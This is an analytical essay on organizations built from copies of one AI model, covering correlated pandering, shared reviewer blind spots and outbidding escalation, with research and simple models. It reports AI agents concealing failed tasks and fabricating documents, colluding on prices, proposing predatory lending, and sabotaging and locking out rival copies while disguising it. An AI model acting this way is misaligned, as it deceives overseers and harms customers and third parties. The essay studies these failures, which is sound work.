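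In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies can match when only agreement counts. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match another player's answer, or avoid matching it, without communicating. The people could earn a dollar, while the models only read about a reward in their prompts. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

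| Players | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

A reward for matching moved the models toward the most obvious answer. They chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases when any positive number was acceptable, and in 78.8% of cases when they had to match. These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that models would abandon evidence to match. But in an office where every copy has read the covering note, the director's opinion is an obvious answer to match on.

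### Whether rewards make copies differ

The last column of the table shows that the prospect of a reward can make copies diverge, but much less than people do. Agreement between copies fell by about half, from 58% to 27%, while agreement between people fell by about three quarters. The models varied widely. When they had to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, but copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, as often as when any answer would do. Models that reason before answering did better than the rest. The data are from November 2025, so current models may do better.

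The models usually understood the task. In their written reasoning, they often concluded that they should pick something obscure, but two copies that reason this way can settle on the same obscure answer. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies of a fully deterministic model with the same prompt must always match, which is the worst possible result when the aim is to differ. Real copies have some randomness, but raising it to the highest available setting didn't significantly reduce agreement. Models given personas based on the human participants still did much worse than people. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on average, though it helped models that don't reason before answering.

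Explicit randomization worked better. When the models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time. A director who wants five copies to explore five suppliers can avoid overlap by assigning each copy a different supplier.

Rewards for individual success may not make copies compete either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that cost all of them the same, and each was supposed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private message channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic judged that they were still colluding, though matching prices alone don't prove it, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up at the same price,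 close to cost. Human sellers collude too, and the experiment had no human group for comparison, but Lazear and Rosen's contest assumes that contestants don't collude. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate with each other.

Uniform behaviour can also hurt the agents themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy in this game and defected at the same moment, which ruined their rewards.

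Copies spread out more readily when they can see the consequences of crowding. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated fifty agents choosing among twenty freight carriers daily for thirty days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier. As crowded carriers raised their prices, agents tried others. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. With this information, a copy can see which carriers to avoid, which it couldn't learn from a reward for being different alone.

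Some training methods use the same subtraction as yardstick comparison, though rewards in training have a more lasting effect than those in a prompt. In group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a program draws several answers to one request from the same model, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers pander equally, pandering raises the average as much as it raises each score, so the training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the answers that pander more score higher, the training makes pandering more common.

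### Benchmarks from outside the group

To detect a bias that all the copies share, the director has to compare them with something that lacks it. The choice of benchmark therefore determines which biases the comparison can reveal.

| Benchmark for a copy's report | Common luck | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Other copies' reports | Cancels | Cancels |
| A fixed target | Remains | Remains |
| The checked result of the same job | Cancels | Remains |
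| A different model's report on the same job | Cancels | The difference between the two models' biases remains |

A fixed target avoids the noise in a rival's result. Lazear and Rosen calculated that comparison with a fixed target has half the variance of comparison with one opponent when there is no shared error. But if the director sets a target of $60,000 and the copies report an average of $100,000, she still can't tell whether steel was cheap or the copies exaggerated.

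Checking actual results solves this. Suppose an auditor checks the invoices at warehouse B and finds savings of $82,000 where the copy reported $102,000. Steel prices affected both figures equally, so the $20,000 gap is exaggeration. Every copy exaggerates by the same $20,000, so the director can use this one audit to correct all five reports and find the true total of $400,000. With human buyers, an audit at warehouse B would reveal that buyer's $10,000 exaggeration but not the $40,000 exaggeration at warehouse E.

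Real copies won't all overstate by the same amount. If their exaggeration varies from job to job with a standard deviation of $5,000, the average of four randomly chosen audits will typically be off by $2,500. The director would also need separate audits for different kinds of work, because pandering can vary with the kind of request.

Nobody can check forecasts for the second factory against results before it exists, but the director could test the copies on factories that the company considered ten years ago. The director would give them the old files with a similarly enthusiastic covering note, then compare their forecasts with what happened. Human analysts who remember how those projects turned out would be useless for this test. Copies are suitable as long as the outcomes weren't in their training data, and a company's internal records are less likely to have been included than information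 about famous projects.

A prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast, is a less promising benchmark if the traders are copies. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, observe that such markets depend on traders making independent errors. In their title, they name preference optimization, a form of approval training, as a cause of uniformity among AI traders.

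A different model is easier to obtain than a checked result, but comparing the copies with it reveals only part of their bias. If the warehouse copies overstate by $20,000 and the other model would overstate by $15,000, the director will see a gap of only $5,000. Models from different developers can also have the same preferences. In the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same carrier most often on the first day, and mixing the three had no clearly detectable effect on concentration. They may have agreed because the carrier was good, since in one simulated market the favourite combined a low price with high reliability. A gap between two models' reports on the same invoices is therefore a good reason for an audit, though it is a poor measure of the bias.

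## Managers and reviewers who share their subordinates' bias

The director can't audit everything herself. Companies usually handle this by adding reviewers, who look for errors, and managers, who summarize their subordinates' reports and pass them on. If the reviewers and managers are copies of the analysts' model, they may overlook the same errors that the analysts tend to make.

### Three reviewers with one blind spot

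Suppose a report on the second factory contains a fault, and three reviewers each have a 70% chance of catching it. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they always fail together, all three miss it 30% of the time, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first one misses.

Most panels fall somewhere in between. If the reviewers share a single fate with probability ρ and are otherwise independent,

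probability that all three miss = ρ × 0.3 + (1 − ρ) × 0.027.

Scarinci and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.53 between two prompts on one model. At that correlation, three copies would miss the fault 17% of the time. Kohli's estimates for people imply a correlation of around 0.1, and three human reviewers would then miss it about 5% of the time. These figures are rough guides, since both studies measured other kinds of work. Three people who all fear the director would miss the fault more than 5% of the time.

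The formula also treats all faults alike, although a copy will catch some kinds much more easily than others. Suppose three quarters of the faults are slips, such as a wrong sum, and the rest are figures the analyst shaded toward the director's view. Each copy catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the shaded figures, because it would have shaded them the same way. It still catches 70% of all faults, so an ordinary test would not distinguish it from a reviewer that catches 70% of each kind.

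Even if the copies catch faults independently of one another, three copies let through only 0.1% of the slips but 73% of the leans. Together they miss 18% of all faults, nearly all of them leans. The director receives a report that three reviewers have approved, and its sums are correct, but it still leans toward her view. Adding a fourth copy would reduce the share of missed faults only from 18% to 16%. Adding instead an outside reviewer who catches half of the slips and half of the leans would reduce it to 9%.

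The director can also get better reviews from the copies she has by leaving her covering note out of the reviewer's file. A reviewer that hasn't seen the note may catch most of the leans toward her view, but it would still miss errors the copies make regardless of who asks, such as underestimating building costs.

### Distortion that grows with rank

Reviewers can work in parallel, but each manager edits the estimate passed up by the rank below. Suppose the analysts' honest estimate of the building cost is $100 million, and each manager lowers it by $2 million because the director hopes for a cheap factory. After k ranks, the figure is too low by $2 million × k. If the managers instead make independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of $2 million, the errors partly cancel and the typical total error is $2 million × √k.

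The table compares these with a third case, in which each manager moves the figure a fifth of the way toward the director's estimate of $90 million (a pandering weight λ of 0.2). Errors are in millions of dollars.

| Ranks | Same bias at each rank | Independent errors | A fifth of the way to the director's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
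| 9 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 8.7 |

In the last column the error can't exceed $10 million, because a manager has no reason to go beyond what the director already believes. After four ranks, though, the analysts' own estimate makes up only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the figure that reaches her. Each added rank also makes the distortion harder to correct. If she thinks λ is 0.25 when it is really 0.2, her corrected figure is off by $0.7 million after one rank and by $2.9 million after four.

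Errors also add up when human managers all pander upward. Four people who each take an average of $2 million off a cost estimate produce the same $8 million error as four copies. But people differ in how much they take off, so a company with several divisions might notice that one chain of managers always reports higher costs than another. Chains of copies would all understate costs by about the same amount.

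Copies may not add a new distortion at every rank. A manager agent that receives an already slanted report may find it acceptable and pass it on unchanged. The error then stays at $2 million however long the chain is, and none of the ranks of review the director paid for corrects it.

### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic tested a manager of this kind in a small shop at its San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran the shop with help from the company Andon Labs. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling things at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claudius got newer models, better tools and a manager.

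The manager was another agent, named Seymour Cash, introduced partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. It set Claudius targets, such as selling a hundred items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared message channel. It also told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to keep the margin on every sale at 50% or more.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The shop loses the full price on a refund or credit but only part of it on a discount. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money despite its manager.

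The two agents also made mistakes together. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem, and the manager praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Another staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and the manager cancelled the plan. Few human shop managers would have known about the law either. On some nights the agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", until stricter prompts stopped them.

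Anthropic observed that the manager had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper, Claudius, and thought this natural because both ran on the same model. It suspected that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius requested leniency because it was inclined to please a customer, and the manager reviewing the request had the same inclination.

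This case is telling, but it is weak evidence about the effect of shared weights. Anthropic had changed the models and tools as well as adding a manager, and staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts might have fallen anyway. Nobody tried a human manager or one that ran on a different model. Approving eight in nine requests isn't necessarily too lenient, since a good manager might do the same if staff asked only when they had a strong case. The rise in refunds is harder to excuse, but human managers also meet discount targets by giving the money away in other forms.

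### Senior agents and the majority below them

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested senior agents more systematically with a set of tasks called RI-Bench. One task imitates how a machine-learning conference chooses papers. An agent acting as area chair reads a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommends acceptance or rejection. A second agent, the program chair, reads the recommendation and the same material, then makes the final decision.

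The researchers wrote the reviews so that counting votes and weighing arguments would lead to different answers. Three reviewers opposed the real conference's decision and gave only generic reasons. The fourth supported it with specific points from the paper. Eight models each judged 118 papers with reviews like these.

The program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, so the program chair corrected few of the area chair's errors and added few new ones. The program chair may have deferred to the area chair, but both seem to have run on the same model in each case, and two copies that read the same file will usually agree anyway. Either way, the program chair provided almost no independent check on the area chair's recommendations.

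The chairs followed the generic majority in 48% of cases, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Agents that saw only the paper reached the majority's verdict 31% of the time, so the reviews accounted for about 17 percentage points of the 48. Removing the numerical scores hardly changed the result, so the chairs were responding to the reviewers' stated opinions. In a smaller test with four models, the chairs followed a two-to-one majority in 28% of cases and a four-to-one majority in 62%.

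Xie and colleagues then gave the agents a short list of duties: the area chair should weigh arguments by the quality of their evidence instead of counting votes, and the program chair should decide independently and overrule any recommendation that merely tallied opinions. Majority following fell from 48% to 28%, slightly below the 34% for agents that had the same duties but saw only the paper. Claude Opus 5 barely changed, going from 20% to 19%, and its original rate had already matched its rate when it saw only the papers.

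However, the list of duties did little to make the two ranks decide differently. The program chair still agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 cases, and a single small model produced 28 of the 48 disagreements. The improvement came mainly from better recommendations by the area chair. The list also had a drawback, because it lowered agreement with the majority from 99% to 91% when the majority gave specific reasons and supported the conference's real decision.

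The chairs may sometimes have been right to follow the majority. In a small pilot, two machine-learning specialists compared the lone dissenter's points with a generic reviewer's on four papers. They found the dissenter's points accurate more often, but one specialist judged the majority side better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other on three. RI-Bench measures whether a senior agent checks its subordinates' work, rather than whether it panders to someone above it. The pressure on the chairs came from the reviewers below them, and no director above them had a favourite answer.

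Two other tasks suggest that checking a fact against the record is easier than preserving the limitations on a claim. In one, an agent acting as a judge wrote rulings on real Supreme Court cases after researchers planted a false procedural fact in one lawyer's argument. The correct record was in the file, and only 2.9% of rulings repeated the falsehood, though the models may have remembered some of the cases. In the other, an agent wrote the report of a British parliamentary inquiry. For 47% of the claims it cited, it dropped both of the limitations the witness had given, such as a small sample. A list of duties cut this to 33%. These rates depend heavily on who judges the report, since three human annotators put the loss at between 14% and 85%.

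Any manager in a chain can drop a caveat, and similarity between copies could reduce this loss. Suppose each of three managers would keep 53% of the original caveats. If they choose independently, only 0.53³, or 15%, reach the top. If all three judge by the same standard, the second and third keep every caveat the first kept, so 53% reach the top. The similarity that makes copies poor at catching one another's faults could therefore make them better at passing on what the first copy thought important.

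### Failures that subordinates leave out

Managers and reviewers can also miss a problem because the subordinate never reports it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. In some, the tool for opening a file was broken, and in others the file didn't contain the answer or the document to download didn't exist. The user hadn't pressured the agents to hide these problems.

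Across 11 models, agents usually didn't report failures. In four of the five types of task, the average share that went unreported was between 61% and 76%. In the fifth type, the agent couldn't open the requested file but could open another with a similar name. In 54% of those tasks, it answered from the wrong file without saying so. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name 45% of the time.

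Guo and colleagues call this upward deception, but their definition only requires that the final report suggest success where the work failed, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. They compare it with human subordinates who hide failures to protect their image or avoid punishment. A copy has neither reason, and they suggest that training for answers that look helpful and complete leads agents to fill in what is missing. Most of the models date from 2025, and one of them, GPT-5, reported every missing document in the last type of task. The superior in these tests was a user, so the results don't show how often agents hide failures from a manager agent.

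A manager that reads only the final report can't detect an omission of this kind. But an agent's software can log every file the agent opened and every error message it received, so a manager agent could compare the report with the log. Few human employees leave such a complete record. The manager can't use the log to detect a slanted judgement, because the slanting happens in the text the copy writes.

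Managers can sometimes spot false reports by comparing subordinates with one another. Anthropic had an agent make a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts' information partly overlapped, and one scout sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The agent could find the liar because the honest scouts contradicted it. If all four scouts had been copies that shaded their reports in the same direction, no honest scout would have contradicted them.

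A manager agent may also prefer work that resembles its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models used as judges can recognize their own writing and tend to favour it.

A model's preference for its own work isn't pandering, because it has nothing to do with a superior's wishes, and people often overrate their own work too. But it weakens one possible remedy, which is to add a few human analysts to the twenty copies. If the director lets a manager agent on the same model choose which reports to send up, the manager may discard the best human report. The risk is greatest if the manager recognizes a copy's work as it would its own. The director would do better to read the human reports herself or have a different model choose.

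### Organizations compared with single agents

An organization of copies can behave worse than one copy working alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, compared the two on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, the organization was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns communicated by email and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, it was a software team that built a system to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

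With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from the borrowers who paid the most in fees, many of them poor or from minority groups. A single agent refused and proposed fairer loans. An organization running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income postal areas and giving them loans designed to lead to refinancing. It also recommended documents to defend the practice against regulators.

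To check the AI graders, people rated 74 of the consultancy proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organizations' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but about 78% of the gap in the AI graders' scores remained after the researchers removed the refusals.

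Shen and colleagues blame the division of tasks and poor coordination. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the whole plan. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the messages and sometimes stopped writing to them. In one software project, one agent listed limiting misinformation as a goal in the documentation, while another wrote code that ranked misleading articles higher. False articles made up 88% of that system's top recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's system.

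The reviewers on the software teams did little to help. They tended to run the existing tests and approve their colleagues' work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One reviewer had written a more balanced method for ranking news but still approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation.

The gap between the single agent and the organization varied by model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in AI-graded ethics on the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared on the sepsis task. On the news task, both the single agent and the organization improved, but the gap remained at 0.14. The OpenAI models tested showed no consistent gap, in one case because the single agent also scored poorly.

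This study provides very little evidence about correlated pandering. The single agents and the organizations ran on the same model, so shared weights can't explain the difference between them. Some organizations mixed agents with different instructions, but none mixed models or included people, so the results don't show whether a more varied team would have done better. Some agents objected, which shows that copies in different roles can disagree. The closest thing to pandering was that agents tended to accommodate one another. When one proposed something unethical, others often added a warning but kept the proposal.

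Reports can also become less accurate as they pass between agents even when no agent is trying to please a superior. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post, describes a simulated company in which five agents with different roles dealt with a customer's outage. The finance agent's summary mentioned "release timing" but left out the decision that had caused the delay. The engineering agent worked from that summary, and the operations agent worked from engineering's. The company's final records omitted the cause and had a billing clock wrongly stopped.

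When all five agents later received the decisive evidence, they did not correct the records. A single agent given the same scenario kept the records accurate. Pressure from the company's leaders made no apparent difference, which suggests that dividing the work caused the failure. The post describes several earlier scenarios in which the agents behaved well, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

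### Procedures and stated duties

In the shop, a procedure helped more than the manager did. Claudius had tended to respond to requests for new products by immediately quoting a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools first. Its prices and delivery estimates went up but became more realistic, and Anthropic counted the new instruction among its most effective changes. A separate agent that designed and sold clothing also did well, which Anthropic attributed partly to its job being clearly separate from Claudius's.

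This kind of procedure works because it brings in information from outside the model. The price on a supplier's website doesn't change when the shopkeeper wants to please a customer. A manager that only judges whether the shopkeeper's request sounds reasonable adds another opinion from the same model. For the second factory, the director could require every report to include quotes from three builders, and have the reviewers check the quotes before they read the conclusion.

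Stating an agent's duties takes less effort, and it helped in both studies that tried it, the one on RI-Bench and one in which Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problem promptly. On tasks where the agents had to read files, these instructions reduced concealment from 64–83% of cases to 25–50%. The director still couldn't trust a report of success without checking it.

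A badly designed procedure can make concealment more common. Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, concealment by the same three models fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. A form with no space for "I could not open the file" encourages an agent to fill in something else. People also invent entries when a form won't accept a blank, though some ask what they should write.

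Copies have an advantage in following procedures because they can all receive a new rule the same afternoon, while human staff need training and reminders. But a gap in the rule affects every copy. If copies manage five warehouses, a discount limit that doesn't mention refunds could fail in all five at once, whereas one of five human managers might ask whether refunds count.

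## How copies change predictions of escalation

Subordinates who want to please a superior sometimes guess her goals and propose pursuing them faster than she has asked. Outbidding occurs when several subordinates compete for her favour, each making a more extreme proposal than his rivals. Historians of Nazi Germany have used this kind of process to explain how a whole government became more radical, often without detailed orders from the top.

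### Subordinates who anticipate a leader

The German historian Hans Mommsen called the process "cumulative radicalization". Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, explained the term as a build-up of forces within the Nazi regime that constantly pushed one another into more radical measures. Mommsen (2012), in *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship*, described an administration that fragmented while the party set up new agencies with their own agendas. He also called Hitler a "weak dictator". According to an essay on his work from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre, he meant that Hitler avoided decisions of principle and left his subordinates to fight among themselves.

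*Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) takes its title from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a food ministry official. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended to do, so everyone had a duty to "work towards" him along the lines he would wish. Kershaw's examples include two rival party bosses in annexed Poland, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser. Hitler asked only that his regional leaders there be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Forster and Greiser then competed in brutality to report it first.

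Hitler often let a policy come from an underling and then adopted it as his own irrevocable decision, according to the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*. Kershaw's list of the people who offered him policies includes officials who wanted promotion, businessmen who wanted to ruin a competitor, and conservatives who disliked the Nazis but feared the Bolsheviks more. Because the goal was vague, they could all work toward it despite their very different motives.

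Kershaw found no institution or individual capable of restraining Hitler after February 1938. Some officials still objected to particular plans. When Greiser proposed in 1942 to kill 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis, others warned that the killings would be hard to keep secret and would help foreign propaganda. Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask Hitler again.

Historians disagree about how much this competition explains. Mommsen held that Hitler never gave a formal order for the "Final Solution", while others have tried to date his decision. Kershaw stresses that Hitler repeatedly set the tone in his speeches. The mechanism can still be considered apart from this dispute, and it requires a superior with a known but vague wish, rivals who differ in how far they will go, a habit of adopting the boldest proposal, and few people who object.

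### A model of outbidding

Copies of one AI model differ from one another much less than Hitler's subordinates did. A simple model, which does not come from a published study, illustrates how this affects the outcome.

Suppose the director wants lower costs and has already cut her company's budget by 5%. Each quarter, ten managers propose a new total cut, and she adopts the largest. Each proposal has three parts:

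proposal = current policy + b + individual variation.

The shared bias, b, is the amount by which the managers on average go beyond the current policy because they know what she wants. Individual variation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and any two managers' variations have a correlation of ρ. It can be split into a part that all the managers share, with a standard deviation of σ√ρ, and a part of each manager's own, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The part they share averages zero over many quarters. By adopting the largest proposal, the director picks the manager whose own part is highest, so

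expected rise per round = b + σ√(1 − ρ) × c.

Here c is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0 for one subordinate, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table gives the expected rise per quarter, in percentage points of the budget, when b is 0.5 and σ is 1.

| Subordinates | Independent, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Identical, ρ = 1 |
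|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.01 | 2.27 | 1.29 | 0.50 |

After ten quarters, the cut will on average have risen from 5% to about 25% with ten independent managers, about 15% with ten managers whose correlation is 0.9, and 10% with ten identical managers. About 75% of the increase under independent managers comes from the director picking the boldest proposal. If b were zero, so that the managers were on average no bolder than the current policy, ten independent managers would still raise the cut by an average of 1.54 points a quarter, while identical copies would on average leave it unchanged.

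But b may differ between copies and people. Ten identical copies would escalate as fast as the ten independent managers if the copies' bias were 2.04 instead of 0.5. One training update can raise the bias of every copy, as the GPT-4o episode showed. The copies' results are also harder to predict in any one company. Their total after ten quarters typically differs from its average by 3.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the independent managers, because the copies' shared quirks don't cancel out.

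The model leaves out some ways people make outbidding worse. Managers who see that the boldest proposal always wins will learn to be bolder, and the director may promote the boldest of them. Copies lack the managers' ambition, but a copy whose prompt tells it to get its plan adopted has a reason to outbid its rivals if its files show which plans won before.

Communication may reduce the variety further. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the preferences of interacting agents converged, and that the remedies tested did not solve the problem. In the model, ρ would then rise each quarter, and outbidding would weaken as the copies grew more alike.

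Even identical copies keep raising the cut, because each quarter's proposals start from the last quarter's policy. A shared bias grows with each rank of managers in much the same way. The director could prevent the quarterly escalation by using fresh copies that see the original 5% and the company's accounts but not the later increases. They would propose about 5.5% every time.

### Who objects

Escalation can also stop because someone refuses to go along with it. Suppose each of ten subordinates would object to a particular step with a probability of 0.1. If they decide independently, the probability of at least one objection is

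1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the ten are copies that always decide alike, the probability that anyone objects is only 0.10, but when one objects, all ten do. Copies and people both average one objection per round, though the copies' objections are concentrated in fewer rounds.

If a single objection is enough to make the director reconsider, human staff are much more likely than copies to restrain her. If she overrules individuals and stops only when at least half her staff refuse, ten independent people will stop her about 0.2% of the time and ten copies 10% of the time. In practice, the people's rate could be higher because a first objection may encourage others to object, or lower if she punishes the first person who does.

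If the copies all refuse, the director has nobody to do the work, at least at first. She can then reword the request and give it to ten new copies that have no record of the refusal, or switch to a different model. Ten human employees who had refused the original request would recognize the reworded one.

### What the model predicts

The calculations lead to five predictions that an experiment could test. The table gives the figures for ten independent people and for ten copies with a correlation of 0.9, assuming both groups have the same bias and the same individual tendency to object.

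| Outcome | Ten independent people | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise per round | 2.04 | 0.99 |
| Extra rise per round with 100 subordinates | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Rounds with exactly one objector | 39% | 4% |
| Rounds in which at least half object | 0.2% | 9% |
| Average change per round if the director favours caution | −2.04 | −0.99 |

So copies should outbid one another less than people do, and adding more copies should make less difference than adding more people. Lone objectors should be rarer among copies, because either all the copies or none of them will tend to refuse. The evaluator's preference should also determine which way the policy moves. If the director prefers small cuts and adopts the most cautious proposal, the same mechanism should lead both people and copies to make the policy milder.

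A researcher could test these predictions by giving groups of people, groups of copies and groups of different models the same series of budget decisions under a superior with a known preference. The superior would favour cuts in half the groups and oppose them in the other half. To separate bias from selection, the researcher would also need groups whose superior adopts the middle proposal. In those groups, the policy should move by about b per round, regardless of ρ.

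### Many drafts bring selection back

The advantage of similarity shrinks if the director asks for many drafts and keeps the one she likes best. Differences between drafts then affect escalation in the same way as differences between subordinates, and n becomes the number of drafts. If the drafts have a correlation of 0.9, choosing the boldest of a hundred raises the cut by 1.29 points a quarter, compared with 0.50 for a single draft.

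Repetition alone is an inefficient way to do this. At that correlation, it would take about a million drafts to match the 2.04 points of ten independent managers. A director who asks one copy for ten plans that range from cautious to drastic will probably reach that level much sooner, because the request creates the variety.

Shapira and colleagues proved exactly how such selection changes behaviour. Give each draft a rank, U, equal to the share of the model's drafts that score no higher than it does. Keeping the best of N drafts changes the rate of any behaviour, such as proposing a drastic cut, by

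N × covariance of the behaviour with U^(N − 1),

where the covariance is measured across single drafts. With ten drafts, one of middling rank (U = 0.5) has a weight of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, while one that outscores 95% of the others has a weight of 0.63. The result therefore depends almost entirely on what the highest-scoring drafts have in common. If those tend to be the drastic ones, the director will see more drastic plans than the model usually writes. If she prefers caution, she will see more cautious ones.

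One model can give substantially different answers to the same question about escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models thousands of questions about nuclear policy, running each question five times per model. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a course of action to a nuclear-armed state, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. All five runs gave the same recommendation on only 43% of these prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others.

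For DeepSeek's model, that share was 42%. An official who asked it five times and kept the most forceful answer would get a nuclear option on at least 42% of prompts, although the model chose one in no more than 23% of its individual answers. Copies of such a model often give different answers in situations like these. The order of the options also changed at random between runs, but in the escalation scenarios the models only slightly favored any position in the list.

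### Whether the evaluator sets the direction

The closest test of the last prediction is an auditing experiment. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had agents play a senior associate at an audit firm, using twelve settings of models from four families. Each agent estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as the allowance for customers who won't pay. Someone then told it, without giving evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low.

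The agents changed their estimates when challenged by the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings not when challenged by the client's chief financial officer. Some models moved in whichever direction the challenger wanted, as predicted. Others moved only toward the more conservative estimate, so their copies would all give in to a superior who wanted more caution but not to one who wanted a bolder figure. An organization's choice of model can therefore determine which kinds of escalation are possible.

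Wang also tested ambition, which helped drive the rivals in Kershaw's account. In some versions, the partner hinted at a career benefit, or the client's finance chief hinted at a job. The agents then revised their estimates less and named the offer as a threat to their independence. This is some evidence that rewards won't make copies try to outdo one another as they do people. But auditing has explicit rules against such inducements, and the model's training data probably included them, so the agents might not treat an offer of promotion in an ordinary company as a threat. Wang compared the agents with earlier studies of human auditors and did not test people on the same cases. Each challenge also concerned a single estimate, so the experiment can't show whether small concessions add up over many rounds.

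If twenty copies keep telling the director that her cuts are wise, she may come to want larger ones, which would raise b each quarter and add to escalation. An experiment on individual decisions gives some reason to doubt this. The chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, but on average it made people's choices less polarized and, where a question had a right answer, more accurate. A more sycophantic version moderated choices less. The useful information in the answers seems to have outweighed the flattery. That might not hold for a director whose reputation depends on the plan, and according to the study, the effects may be stronger where people's identity or ego is involved.

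### Copies with conflicting instructions

Escalation can also happen without outbidding. Anthropic set up what it called a turf war, in which three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine. Each copy's instructions named a different programming language, and each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours.

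Copies of every model tested soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, protected their own and tried to shut their rivals out of the machine, and some disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one copy winning by force or never reached a settlement. But 98% of runs with the newer Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, although in some of these one copy first locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. After many truces, the copies cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict in a note and asked for a human to step in.

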